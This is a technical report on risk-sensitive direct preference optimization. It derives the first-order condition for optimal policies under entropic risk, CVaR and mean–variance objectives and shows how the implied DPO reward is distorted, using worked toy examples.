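# Optimal policies and implied rewards when direct preference optimization is made risk-sensitive

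## Background: the Gibbs policy, the DPO loss and measures of risk

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method at the time. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the human choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the choices with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

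Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on a closed-form formula for the best policy, meaning the one that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Given that policy, one can use the formula to work backwards to the reward. But expected reward is an average, and some researchers now want to replace it with a criterion that gives bad outcomes more weight. With such a criterion, it is no longer obvious what the best policy looks like, or what a model trained with a DPO-style loss would learn.

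### Responses, preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the complete response, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model this way, which is enough detail for most of the theory. We write π(y) for the probability of response y to a fixed prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

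Each item of preference data holds a prompt, the response an annotator chose (y_w, for "win") and the response the annotator rejected (y_l, for "lose"). Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a reward r(y) and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in rewards matters. Add 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt and no choice probability moves, so no quantity of comparisons can pin that constant down. The model does fix the unit, however: a reward difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

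We use the following toy example throughout. A prompt has three possible responses, one bad, one middling and one good, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer the good response to the middling one 73% of the time, and to the bad one 88% of the time.

### The penalized objective and the Gibbs policy

A policy that maximizes expected reward alone puts all its probability on the best response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it, because the objective penalizes any probability on a response that is not the best. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

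The standard remedy is to charge for departures from the reference policy. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(Y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with Y drawn from π.

The weight β > 0 sets how much reward a departure has to earn. Rafailov and colleagues derive the maximizer in a few lines, and the steps are worth following because later changes to the objective break particular ones. Begin by putting reward and penalty under one sum:

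J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ].

Pull out a factor of −β and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over responses. So let Z be its sum, and divide by it:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

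π_G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π_G is a proper distribution. Replace the denominator by Z·π_G(y). The log Z comes out of the sum, since the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_G).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide. So π_G is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z. This π_G, called the Gibbs policy, is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β and normalized. By the last identity, any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_G.

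The result is much older than DPO. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) calls it classical and traces it through several earlier reinforcement learning algorithms. Korbak and colleagues interpret it in Bayesian terms, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π_G as the posterior.

In the toy case with β = 2, the weights exp(r/2) are 1, 1.649 and 2.718. Dividing them by their sum, 5.367, gives the policy (0.186, 0.307, 0.506). Its expected reward is 1.320 and its penalty is 0.157, so it scores 1.163, which equals 2 log Z as expected. The reference policy scores exactly 1. A policy that always gives the good response has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197, so it scores −0.197. The optimal probability of the good response is 0.867 at β = 0.5 and 0.367 at β = 10.

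For any two responses y₁ and y₂, the odds of y₁ against y₂ under the Gibbs policy are the odds under the reference policy times exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). If β = 2 and y₁ has a reward 10 units lower than y₂, its odds are therefore divided by exp(5), or about 150. This is a large reduction, but the Gibbs policy still gives a positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

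### From the policy back to the reward

Take logarithms of the Gibbs formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

This needs π_ref(y) > 0 for every response, which Rafailov and colleagues assume. As it stands the equation is not much use for computing rewards, because Z runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of length 100. But Z depends only on the prompt. Subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another, and β log Z drops out:

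r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π_G(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π_G(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

Bradley–Terry asks for nothing except this difference. So the probability of a human choice becomes a function of two policies, both of which one can evaluate on the responses at hand. DPO treats the trainable policy π as if it were π_G and fits it to the observed choices by maximum likelihood. With the shorthand h(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the loss is

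L(π) = −E[ log σ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) ) ],

where the expectation runs over the preference data. Call h the implied reward. Training starts from π = π_ref, where h is zero everywhere and each pair contributes log 2 to the loss. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β σ(h(y_l) − h(y_w)). Pairs that h ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their summarization test, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement learning baseline at its best setting.

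Minimizing the DPO loss recovers the Gibbs policy if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the data are plentiful and the policy is flexible enough.

| Response | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Gibbs policy π_G | Implied reward h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.333 | 0.186 | −1.163 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.333 | 0.307 | −0.163 |
| Good | 2 | 0.333 | 0.506 | 0.837 |

Each implied reward is lower than the true one by β log Z, which is 1.163 here, so the differences between rewards are exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy, so the shift changes neither. From each class of equivalent rewards, DPO picks the one for which Z equals 1.

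One can compute h for any policy, whether or not it came from preference training. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), which presents a method for personalizing a model without retraining it, computes h for a model changed only by adding a list of style attributes to the prompt. Any policy that gives every response some probability is trivially the Gibbs policy of its own implied reward. Whether h is informative about the reward that people actually have depends on how the policy was produced. The DPO loss does not contain expected reward. The two are connected only through the formula for π_G, which describes the maximizer of J and is not guaranteed to hold for the maximizer of any other objective.

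### What an average can hide

Suppose one policy gives a response with reward 1, except that once in 10,000 times it produces something dreadful, with reward −100. Another policy always gives a response with reward 0.98. The first policy has the higher expected reward, 0.990 compared with 0.980. It may be the right choice for a tool that suggests names for pets, but probably not for medical advice.

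Failures this rare are easy to miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single response, taking the most likely token at each step. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single responses but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling, so two models that look equally safe on one answer can differ a good deal in the tail. These are fairly small models facing openly harmful requests, and the percentages will not carry over to other systems, but it should still be true in general that a test can miss failures whose probability is well above zero.

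If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per query, a model that handles a million queries a day will fail this way once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave well throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

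One could try to prevent dreadful responses without changing the training objective, by lowering their reward further or filtering outputs. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object to safety methods that constrain the expected harmfulness of outputs, because good outputs can offset bad ones in an expectation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, repeat this argument for changing the objective, but add that too much caution makes a model less helpful and less varied in casual conversation or creative writing. They therefore train one policy that takes the desired level of caution as an input.

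### Measures of risk

A risk functional maps a distribution of rewards to a single number. In this report, a higher number is better. Much of the finance literature uses losses instead, which reverses the signs, and papers on language models use either convention. The mean is the simplest risk functional. In the examples below, X is the reward of a response drawn from the uniform reference policy, so X is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each, and its mean is 1.

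The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure reward that someone would value the same as the gamble. For an increasing utility function u, the certainty equivalent is the number c with u(c) = E[u(X)]. When u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, c cannot exceed the mean of X. For example, if X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and u(t) = √t, then c = ((0 + 1 + 1.414)/3)² ≈ 0.65, while the mean is 1. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, motivate the idea with two lotteries, one that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and one that pays 50 for certain. Most people choose the certain 50, even though both lotteries have mean 50.

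The square root is a poor choice for preference data. The Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to an additive constant, so adding a constant to every reward should raise the value of a usable risk functional by that same constant. Under the square root, an even gamble between 0 and 4 has certainty equivalent 1, but adding 5 to both rewards gives a certainty equivalent of about 6.85 instead of 6. The discount for risk would therefore depend on a constant that cannot be determined from preference comparisons.

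Exponential utility passes the test. Its certainty equivalent is entropic risk,

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)],

where λ > 0 is the risk aversion. For X and λ = 1 it equals 0.691. As λ goes to 0 it tends to the mean, and as λ grows it tends to the worst possible outcome, limits that *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) records; at λ = 10 the value for X is already down to 0.110. A negative λ gives a taste for risk, and λ = −1 puts X at 1.309. The policy with the one-in-10,000 failure, whose mean was 0.990, has entropic risk of about −11.3 at λ = 0.1. One term in the exponential average has swamped the other.

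Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average reward over the worst α-fraction of outcomes. At α = 1/2, the worst half of X includes all of the probability on 0 (a third) and half of the probability on 1 (a sixth), so the CVaR is 1/3. For the policy with the rare failure, CVaR at α = 0.001 is −9.1, because the dreadful response makes up a tenth of that tail. The upper-tail version averages the best α-fraction and gives 5/3 for X at α = 1/2. It suits someone who draws many candidate answers and keeps the best, such as a programmer who can check them with a test suite.

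Some care is needed when outcomes come in lumps. Liu and colleagues first define CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below its α-quantile. For the toy case that quantile is 1, and the conditional mean is 1/2, because the definition takes in all the probability on the middling response instead of half of it. They then use the formula

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − X, 0)] },

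which gives 1/3, with the maximum at b = 1. The two agree for continuous distributions but not here. A formula of this kind is the basis of Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who used it to find the quantile and optimize CVaR in one go. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), deals with finite sets of scenarios. A language model's responses are discrete, so the formula with the maximum is the one to keep.

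CVaR does not depend on how large the rewards above the tail are. If the good response's reward rises from 2 to 20, CVaR at α = 1/2 stays at 1/3, while entropic risk at λ = 1 rises only slightly, from 0.691 to 0.785, and the mean rises to 7. But CVaR is very sensitive to rewards inside the tail. If the bad response's reward drops from 0 to −100, CVaR falls to about −66, though the quantile is still 1.

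Mean–variance is the mean minus c times the variance. X has variance 2/3, so with c = 1/2 the result is 2/3. This is close to the 0.691 from entropic risk because, when λ is small, entropic risk is approximately the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show with a Taylor expansion. The approximation can be very inaccurate for long-odds gambles, because variance penalizes deviations above the mean as much as equal deviations below it. For the lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05, entropic risk with λ = 0.01 is 5.13, a plausible price for a cautious buyer. Mean–variance with the matching c = 0.005 is −187.5, even though the ticket can never lose money.

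*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these as optimized certainty equivalents, though mean–variance is one only for gambles with no outcomes far above the mean.

### Which quantity is random, and where the penalty sits

A risk functional such as CVaR is applied to a random variable, and preference training has more than one candidate for that variable. Maximizing CVaR instead of the mean therefore does not define a training objective until the variable is specified.

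A risk measure can treat either the response or its reward as random. In the first case, each response has a fixed reward, and the uncertainty is about which response the policy will produce. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) and Liu and colleagues define CVaR this way, with y drawn from the policy. In the second case, the reward of a given response is uncertain, because annotators disagree or because a reward model had little training data. Suppose the good response is worth 4 to half of all readers and 0 to the other half, so that its average is still 2. A policy that always gives this response carries no risk in the first case and a lot of risk in the second.

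Preference data alone may not distinguish noise in annotators' judgments from real differences in what they want. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier RLHF projects. The Bradley–Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise around a single reward per response, but differing preferences could also explain these rates.

Methods described as "risk-averse" or "risk-aware" optimize different objectives. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues take the tail over a batch of episodes that start from different prompts, so a few hard prompts can make up the whole tail. This difference disappears when the prompt is held fixed, as it is here. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, account for risk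 within a response by reapplying a risk functional at every token to the value of what might come next, and they arrive at the DPO loss with an extra term.

The other choice concerns the KL penalty. With an ordinary expectation one can write the objective as E[r(Y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), or move the penalty inside as E[r(Y) − β log(π(Y)/π_ref(Y))], and nothing changes. The derivation of the Gibbs policy began with exactly this move. For a risk functional ρ, the two expressions

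ρ(r(Y)) − β KL(π‖π_ref) and ρ( r(Y) − β log(π(Y)/π_ref(Y)) )

are in general different. Both are in use. Liu and colleagues take CVaR of the reward with the penalty already subtracted, so the penalty is inside. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which concerns models that generate by gradually removing noise, adjusts only the cost of the finished sample for risk and leaves the penalty outside.

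The gap between the two forms can be large. In the toy case, take the policy (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) with β = 2. Under the plain expectation, both forms give 1.159. Under CVaR at α = 1/2, the form with the penalty outside gives 0.492 and the form with the penalty inside gives 1.063. The two forms also rank the responses differently. By reward alone, the bad response is the worst, at 0. With the penalty inside, it has the highest return of the three, 1.386, because the policy makes it half as likely as the reference does, which adds 2 log 2 to its return.

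## The condition every optimal policy satisfies

Suppose that each response has a fixed reward and that the KL penalty stays outside the risk functional. The objective is then

J(π) = ρ(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where ρ(π) is the risk functional applied to the reward of a response drawn from π. The derivation of the Gibbs policy began by putting reward and penalty under one sum over responses. That step fails here, because ρ(π) is generally not a sum with one term per response. How much a response adds to a variance, for example, depends on what else the policy might produce. One can still ask what happens to the objective when a little probability moves from one response to another, and this turns out to be enough.

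### Moving probability between two responses

Assume that ρ is smooth, and let g(y) be its derivative with respect to π(y). This is the marginal reward of the response, which mathematicians call the first variation of ρ. Now move a small probability ε from response y₂ to response y₁. The risk functional changes by about ε[g(y₁) − g(y₂)]. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to π(y) is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1, so the penalty changes by about

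εβ [ log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ].

At an optimal policy the two changes must be equal, since otherwise a move in one direction or the other would raise the objective. So g(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g*(y)/β) / Z,

where g* is the marginal reward at π* itself and Z normalizes. Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, derive this condition for generative models in general. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models, using the same move between two responses. They also show that an optimal policy never drops a response that the reference policy can produce. Giving probability ε to a missing response changes ρ by an amount proportional to ε, but it lowers the KL divergence by about ε log(1/ε), which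 is larger once ε is small enough.

If ρ is the mean, then g = r and the formula gives the Gibbs policy. For any other ρ, g* depends on the policy we are looking for, so the formula is an equation to solve rather than a closed form.

Even unsolved, the equation gives us the implied reward. Taking logarithms,

h(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = g*(y) + constant.

The optimal policy for a risk functional is therefore also the Gibbs policy for an ordinary reward, g*, so its implied reward is g* instead of r. If ρ depends only on the distribution of rewards, as all the risk functionals here do, g* is a function of r. Two responses with equal rewards then keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy.

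The exponential in the formula comes from the KL penalty, not from ρ. Bobrin and colleagues derive the same condition for other penalties. If the penalty is based on squared differences between the policies, the factor that multiplies π_ref is linear in g* but cut off at zero, so the optimal policy can give a response zero probability.

### The mean–variance case

Let ρ(π) = m − (κ/2)V, where m is the mean reward under π, V is the variance and κ > 0 sets the aversion to variance. The derivative of m with respect to π(y) is r(y). Since V = E[r²] − m², its derivative is r(y)² − 2m r(y). Completing the square gives

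g(y) = r(y) − (κ/2)(r(y) − m)² + constant.

The condition depends on the policy only through the policy's mean, m, so finding m is enough to solve for the policy. In the toy example with β = 2 and κ = 1, m = 1.400.

| Response | Reward r | Gibbs policy | Mean–variance policy | Marginal reward g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.186 | 0.131 | −0.98 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.92 |
| Good | 2 | 0.506 | 0.531 | 1.82 |

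The bad response has a lower probability than under the Gibbs policy, and the other two have higher probabilities. Although the true rewards are evenly spaced, the marginal reward of the bad response is 1.90 below that of the middling one, which is 0.90 below that of the good one.

The penalty on outcomes far above the mean, which caused the lottery ticket to be undervalued earlier, also affects the policy. The marginal reward rises with r until r = m + 1/κ, then falls. A response whose reward is more than 2/κ above the mean has a lower marginal reward than one whose reward equals the mean.

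To see how bad this can get, add an outstanding response with reward 6 to the toy example, and let the reference policy give each of the four responses probability 1/4. With the same β and κ, the policy (0.110, 0.314, 0.543, 0.033) satisfies the condition. Its mean is 1.598. The outstanding response has gone from 25% to 3.3%, and is now less likely than the bad response, at 11%. Presumably nobody who adds a variance penalty to avoid dreadful responses wants this. (It is not the only policy that satisfies the condition, as we will see below.)

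### Solving the equation by repeated linearization

One way to solve for π* is to guess a policy, compute its marginal reward, run one round of ordinary fine-tuning with that reward held fixed, and repeat with the resulting policy. *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to flow and diffusion models, which turn noise into images or molecules. The mathematics is the same as for language models because it depends only on the distribution over finished outputs.

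Round k starts from the policy π_k, with marginal reward g_k. The algorithm replaces the whole objective, penalty included, by its linear approximation at π_k. It then maximizes this minus η KL(π‖π_k), where η controls how far one round can go. This is the familiar problem from the background section with π_k as the reference policy, so the solution is again an exponential reweighting. Written in terms of implied rewards, the update is

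h_{k+1} = (1 − β/η) h_k + (β/η) g_k + constant.

Each round therefore replaces the implied reward with a weighted average of itself and the current marginal reward. The implied reward stops changing when the two agree up to a constant, which is the condition for an optimum. In *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026) write out the update for upper-tail CVaR and confirm that the optimal distribution is a fixed point. When η = β, the old implied reward gets zero weight. In the three-response example, the mean reward then rises from 1 under the reference policy to 1.294, 1.373 and 1.393, approaching 1.400.

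De Santi and colleagues prove that if J is concave and every step is exact, the shortfall from the optimum after K rounds is at most a constant times KL(π*‖π_ref)/K. Without concavity, and with noisy steps, they prove only that the method converges to a stationary point, meaning a policy that satisfies the first-order condition.

Their clearest experiment is a two-dimensional problem in which a low-cost region contains narrow strips of catastrophic cost. Fine-tuning for expected cost moved the model into the low-cost region, and the average cost of the worst 1% of samples rose from 262.5 to 288.2. Two rounds of Flow Density Control with lower-tail CVaR moved it to a moderate-cost region without strips and cut that average to 90.0.

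The evidence from real applications is weaker. In a molecular design task, De Santi and colleagues report an average reward of 41.8 for the best 0.2% of molecules, against 39.7 for expected-reward fine-tuning. But when Bobrin and colleagues ran the method on the same model and dataset, it scored 38.4 on this measure, slightly below the 38.7 of the model without fine-tuning. They ran each competing method only once on this dataset, so I would not read much into a difference of 0.3. On a second molecular dataset, the method had the best upper tail of all those they compared.

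### Optimized certainty equivalents and the benchmark

For many risk functionals we can avoid the repeated rounds. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

ρ(π) = max over b of { b + E[u(r(Y) − b)] }, with Y drawn from π.

Here u is an increasing, concave utility function with u(0) = 0 and u(t) ≤ t. The criterion adds b directly and applies u only to the difference between the reward and b. Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced this criterion in 1986 and showed in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007) that its negative is a convex risk measure in the sense used in finance.

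Adding a constant to every reward raises the best b and ρ by the same constant, a property needed for working with preference data. A guaranteed reward c has ρ = c, because u(t) ≤ t means that no b does better than b = c.

Call the maximizing value b* the benchmark. For a smooth u it solves E[u′(r(Y) − b*)] = 1. With b held fixed, the expression in braces is linear in the policy, and the coefficient of π(y) is u(r(y) − b), plus a constant. Moving a little probability also shifts b*. But b* is at a maximum, where the expression is flat in b, so a small shift has only a second-order effect. The marginal reward is therefore

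g(y) = u(r(y) − b*),

and the implied reward of the optimal policy is u(r(y) − b*) plus a constant. In other words, it is the utility of the reward measured from a benchmark that the policy itself sets.

Since u is concave, it enlarges differences between rewards below the benchmark relative to equal differences above it. If u is also increasing, a better response never has a lower implied reward. Mean–variance doesn't guarantee this, because its utility function, u(t) = t − (κ/2)t² with the mean as the benchmark, decreases once t exceeds 1/κ. The problem with the outstanding response therefore comes from a utility function that is not increasing, not from risk aversion itself. For entropic risk, the benchmark b* is the entropic risk itself, and for CVaR it is a quantile of the reward.

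The implied reward of a response now depends on which other responses are available. In the mean–variance example, the gap in implied reward between the bad and middling responses is b* + 1/2. This gap is 1.90 with three responses and 2.10 under the four-response policy above, although the two true rewards have not changed. Under expected reward, adding a response would leave the gap at 1.

### A search over one number

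Put the definition of ρ into the objective. We now have two maximizations, one over the policy and one over b, and can do them in either order. Fix b first. What remains is ordinary expected reward with a KL penalty, with u(r − b) as the reward. The maximum is again β log Z. Hence

max over π of J(π) = max over b of F(b), where F(b) = b + β log E_ref[exp(u(r(Y) − b)/β)].

The expectation E_ref runs over responses from the reference policy. One can therefore sample from the reference model once, store the rewards and compute F for as many values of b as one likes. Once b* is known, the policy is explicit:

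π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(r(y) − b*)/β) / Z.

In the three-response example, F reaches its maximum of 0.890 at b = 1.400, which agrees with the repeated rounds above. F is 0.831 at b = 1 and 0.752 at b = 2. For the Gibbs policy, F is 0.868.

Wang and colleagues prove this reduction for CVaR and use it to replace the K rounds of Flow Density Control with one search and one round of fine-tuning. Bobrin and colleagues go further by training the model on stored samples, weighted to match the target distribution. In a test with the image model Stable Diffusion, their method raised the average score of the worst 20% of images from −1.0 to −0.4 in 0.2 GPU-days. Flow Density Control and the method of Wang and colleagues both reached −0.5, in 3.6 and 2.8 GPU-days. Fine-tuning for the ordinary mean also reached −0.5. The test therefore shows a large saving in time but little evidence that a tail objective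 improves the worst scores more than the ordinary mean does.

For a language model, the benchmark generally differs from prompt to prompt, so the search over one number becomes one such search per prompt.

### When the condition has more than one solution

The first-order condition is necessary for a policy to be optimal. Whether it is also sufficient depends on how ρ changes when policies are mixed.

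A policy that always gives the bad response and one that always gives the good response both have zero variance, so under mean–variance with κ = 1 they are worth 0 and 2, an average of 1. A policy that chooses between them by a coin toss also has a mean reward of 1, but its variance is 1, so it is worth only 0.5. Any optimized certainty equivalent behaves this way, because two separate policies can use different benchmarks, while a mixture must use a single one. Formally, ρ is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in π.

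The penalty term −β KL is concave in π, so the objective is the sum of a convex and a concave function and can have several local maxima. A large β makes this less likely, because the concave term then dominates.

For mean–variance, let T(m) be the mean reward of the policy proportional to π_ref exp(g/β), when g is computed with mean m. A policy satisfies the condition when T(m) = m. The slope of T is κ/β times the variance of the reward under that policy. If the rewards span a range R, this variance is at most R²/4, so whenever κR²/4 < β the slope stays below 1 and there is exactly one solution. In the three-response example, the left side is 1 and β is 2, so the solution is unique. The outstanding response raises the left side to 9, so the bound no longer guarantees a unique solution.

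There are three solutions in that case. The one described above has mean 1.598 and scores 0.367. Another has mean 5.989, gives the outstanding response 99.7% of the time and scores 3.233. Its score is so high because a policy that nearly always gives the same response has almost no variance. The third solution lies between them, at a mean of about 2.47, and is a local minimum of F.

The reference policy has mean 2.25, which is on the side of this minimum away from the optimum. Repeated linearization with η = β starts at 2.25, moves to 2.15 and then 2.04, and ends at 1.598, the much worse solution. A search over b that starts at 2.25 and only moves uphill also ends at 1.598. To find the optimum, one has to scan the whole range of rewards.

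De Santi and colleagues list lower-tail CVaR among the concave objectives and upper-tail CVaR among the others, which is the wrong way round. Their 1/K guarantee therefore does not cover lower-tail CVaR, the risk-averse version. The confusion may arise because lower-tail CVaR is concave when one averages the rewards of two gambles outcome by outcome, but not when one mixes their probabilities.

Wang and colleagues likewise state that F is strictly concave for lower-tail CVaR, and therefore that any stationary point of the search is the optimum. Their proof gives one term of the second derivative the wrong sign and omits another. The correct second derivative is a positive variance term minus a term for the density of rewards at b, and either can be larger. Bobrin and colleagues correctly say that F need not be concave for either lower-tail CVaR or mean–variance.

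### Risk-seeking objectives and the dual

Risk-seeking versions of these functionals, such as upper-tail CVaR, use a convex u and replace the maximum over b with a minimum. They are concave because a minimum of linear functions is concave. Adding the strictly concave term −β KL gives an objective with a single maximum, and any policy that satisfies the condition must be that maximum. Matrenok and colleagues prove this for every concave ρ and show that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by at least β KL(π‖π*). The search over one number still works, now as a minimization of F, but swapping the maximum over policies with the minimum over b requires a minimax theorem.

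The main example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, then ρ = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The marginal reward is k(1 − p)^(k−1) for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The condition becomes one equation for p with exactly one solution.

If the reference model solves a hard problem on 10% of attempts, the optimal policy for k = 4 and β = 0.5 solves it on 39.5%, compared with 45.1% when only a single attempt counts (k = 1). If the reference model solves an easy problem on 80% of attempts, the optimal policy solves it on 80.9% with k = 4 and 96.7% with k = 1. At an 80% success rate, at least one of four attempts already succeeds 99.8% of the time, so there is little left to gain, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

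For concave functionals, Bobrin and colleagues also give a dual problem, in which one searches over reward functions instead of policies. For any candidate reward function g, let C(g) be the largest value of ρ(π) − E[g(Y)] over all policies. Then ρ(π) is never more than C(g) + E[g(Y)], and using this bound in the objective gives

J(π) ≤ C(g) + β log E_ref[exp(g(Y)/β)].

The right side does not contain π, so any g gives a ceiling on what every policy can achieve. Under mild conditions, the lowest ceiling equals the best score, and the g that attains it is the marginal reward g* up to a constant. The distance between the ceiling and the score of a given policy is

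[ C(g) + E[g(Y)] − ρ(π) ] + β KL(π‖π_g),

where π_g is the Gibbs policy for g. Both parts are nonnegative. One can therefore take any policy and any guess at its marginal reward, and compute a limit on how much better another policy could be.

This works because the tangents to a concave function lie above it. With risk-averse functionals, the function is convex and its tangents lie below it, so the lowest ceiling can be higher than any value a policy can reach. Scanning over b works for those functionals because it compares all the local maxima directly.

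## Entropic risk over the responses a policy samples

Entropic risk is a good functional to start with, because it is smooth and its benchmark is simply its own value. Write c(π) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ r(Y))] for the certainty equivalent of the reward under π. With the KL penalty outside, the objective is c(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref). Differentiating c with respect to π(y) gives the marginal reward

g(y) = −(1/λ) exp(−λ r(y)) / E[exp(−λ r(Y))].

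By the definition of c, the denominator is exp(−λc). So g(y) = −(1/λ) exp(−λ(r(y) − c)), and an optimal policy satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( −exp(−λ(r(y) − c*)) / (λβ) ) / Z,

where c* is the certainty equivalent of π* itself.

### The double exponential

The outer exponential comes from the KL penalty and the inner one from exponential utility. If the reward r of a response rises slightly, its implied reward rises by exp(−λ(r − c*)) times as much. This factor is 1 when r = c*, more than 1 below c* and less than 1 above it, so the implied reward widens gaps between bad responses and narrows gaps between good ones. If rewards are evenly spaced one unit apart, each implied gap is exp(−λ) times the one below it.

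When λ is small, we can expand the inner exponential:

g(y) = −1/λ + (r(y) − c*) − (λ/2)(r(y) − c*)² + …

Normalization removes the first term because it is the same for every response. As λ goes to 0, only r(y) and constants remain, so the policy becomes the Gibbs policy. The next term is the mean–variance correction with κ = λ.

In the running example with β = 2, solving the condition for several values of λ gives:

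| λ | Bad | Middling | Good | c* | Implied gap, bad to middling | Implied gap, middling to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gibbs) | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 1.320 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 1.297 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.357 | 0.502 | 1.078 | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 0.815 | 2.21 | 0.30 |

Raising λ from 1 to 2 hardly changes the probability of the bad response. It mostly shifts probability from the good response to the middling one. The implied gap between those two is then only 0.30, which does little to offset the KL penalty that pulls their probabilities together.

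DPO takes β log(π/π_ref) to be the reward in a Bradley–Terry model. Applied to the λ = 2 policy, this interpretation implies that annotators prefer the middling response to the bad one 90% of the time and the good response to the middling one 57% of the time. The true figure is 73% in both cases. For the good response against the bad one, it implies 92%, close to the true 88%. The implied ranking is correct, but the interpretation greatly overstates the gap between the bad and middling responses and understates the one between the middling and good responses.

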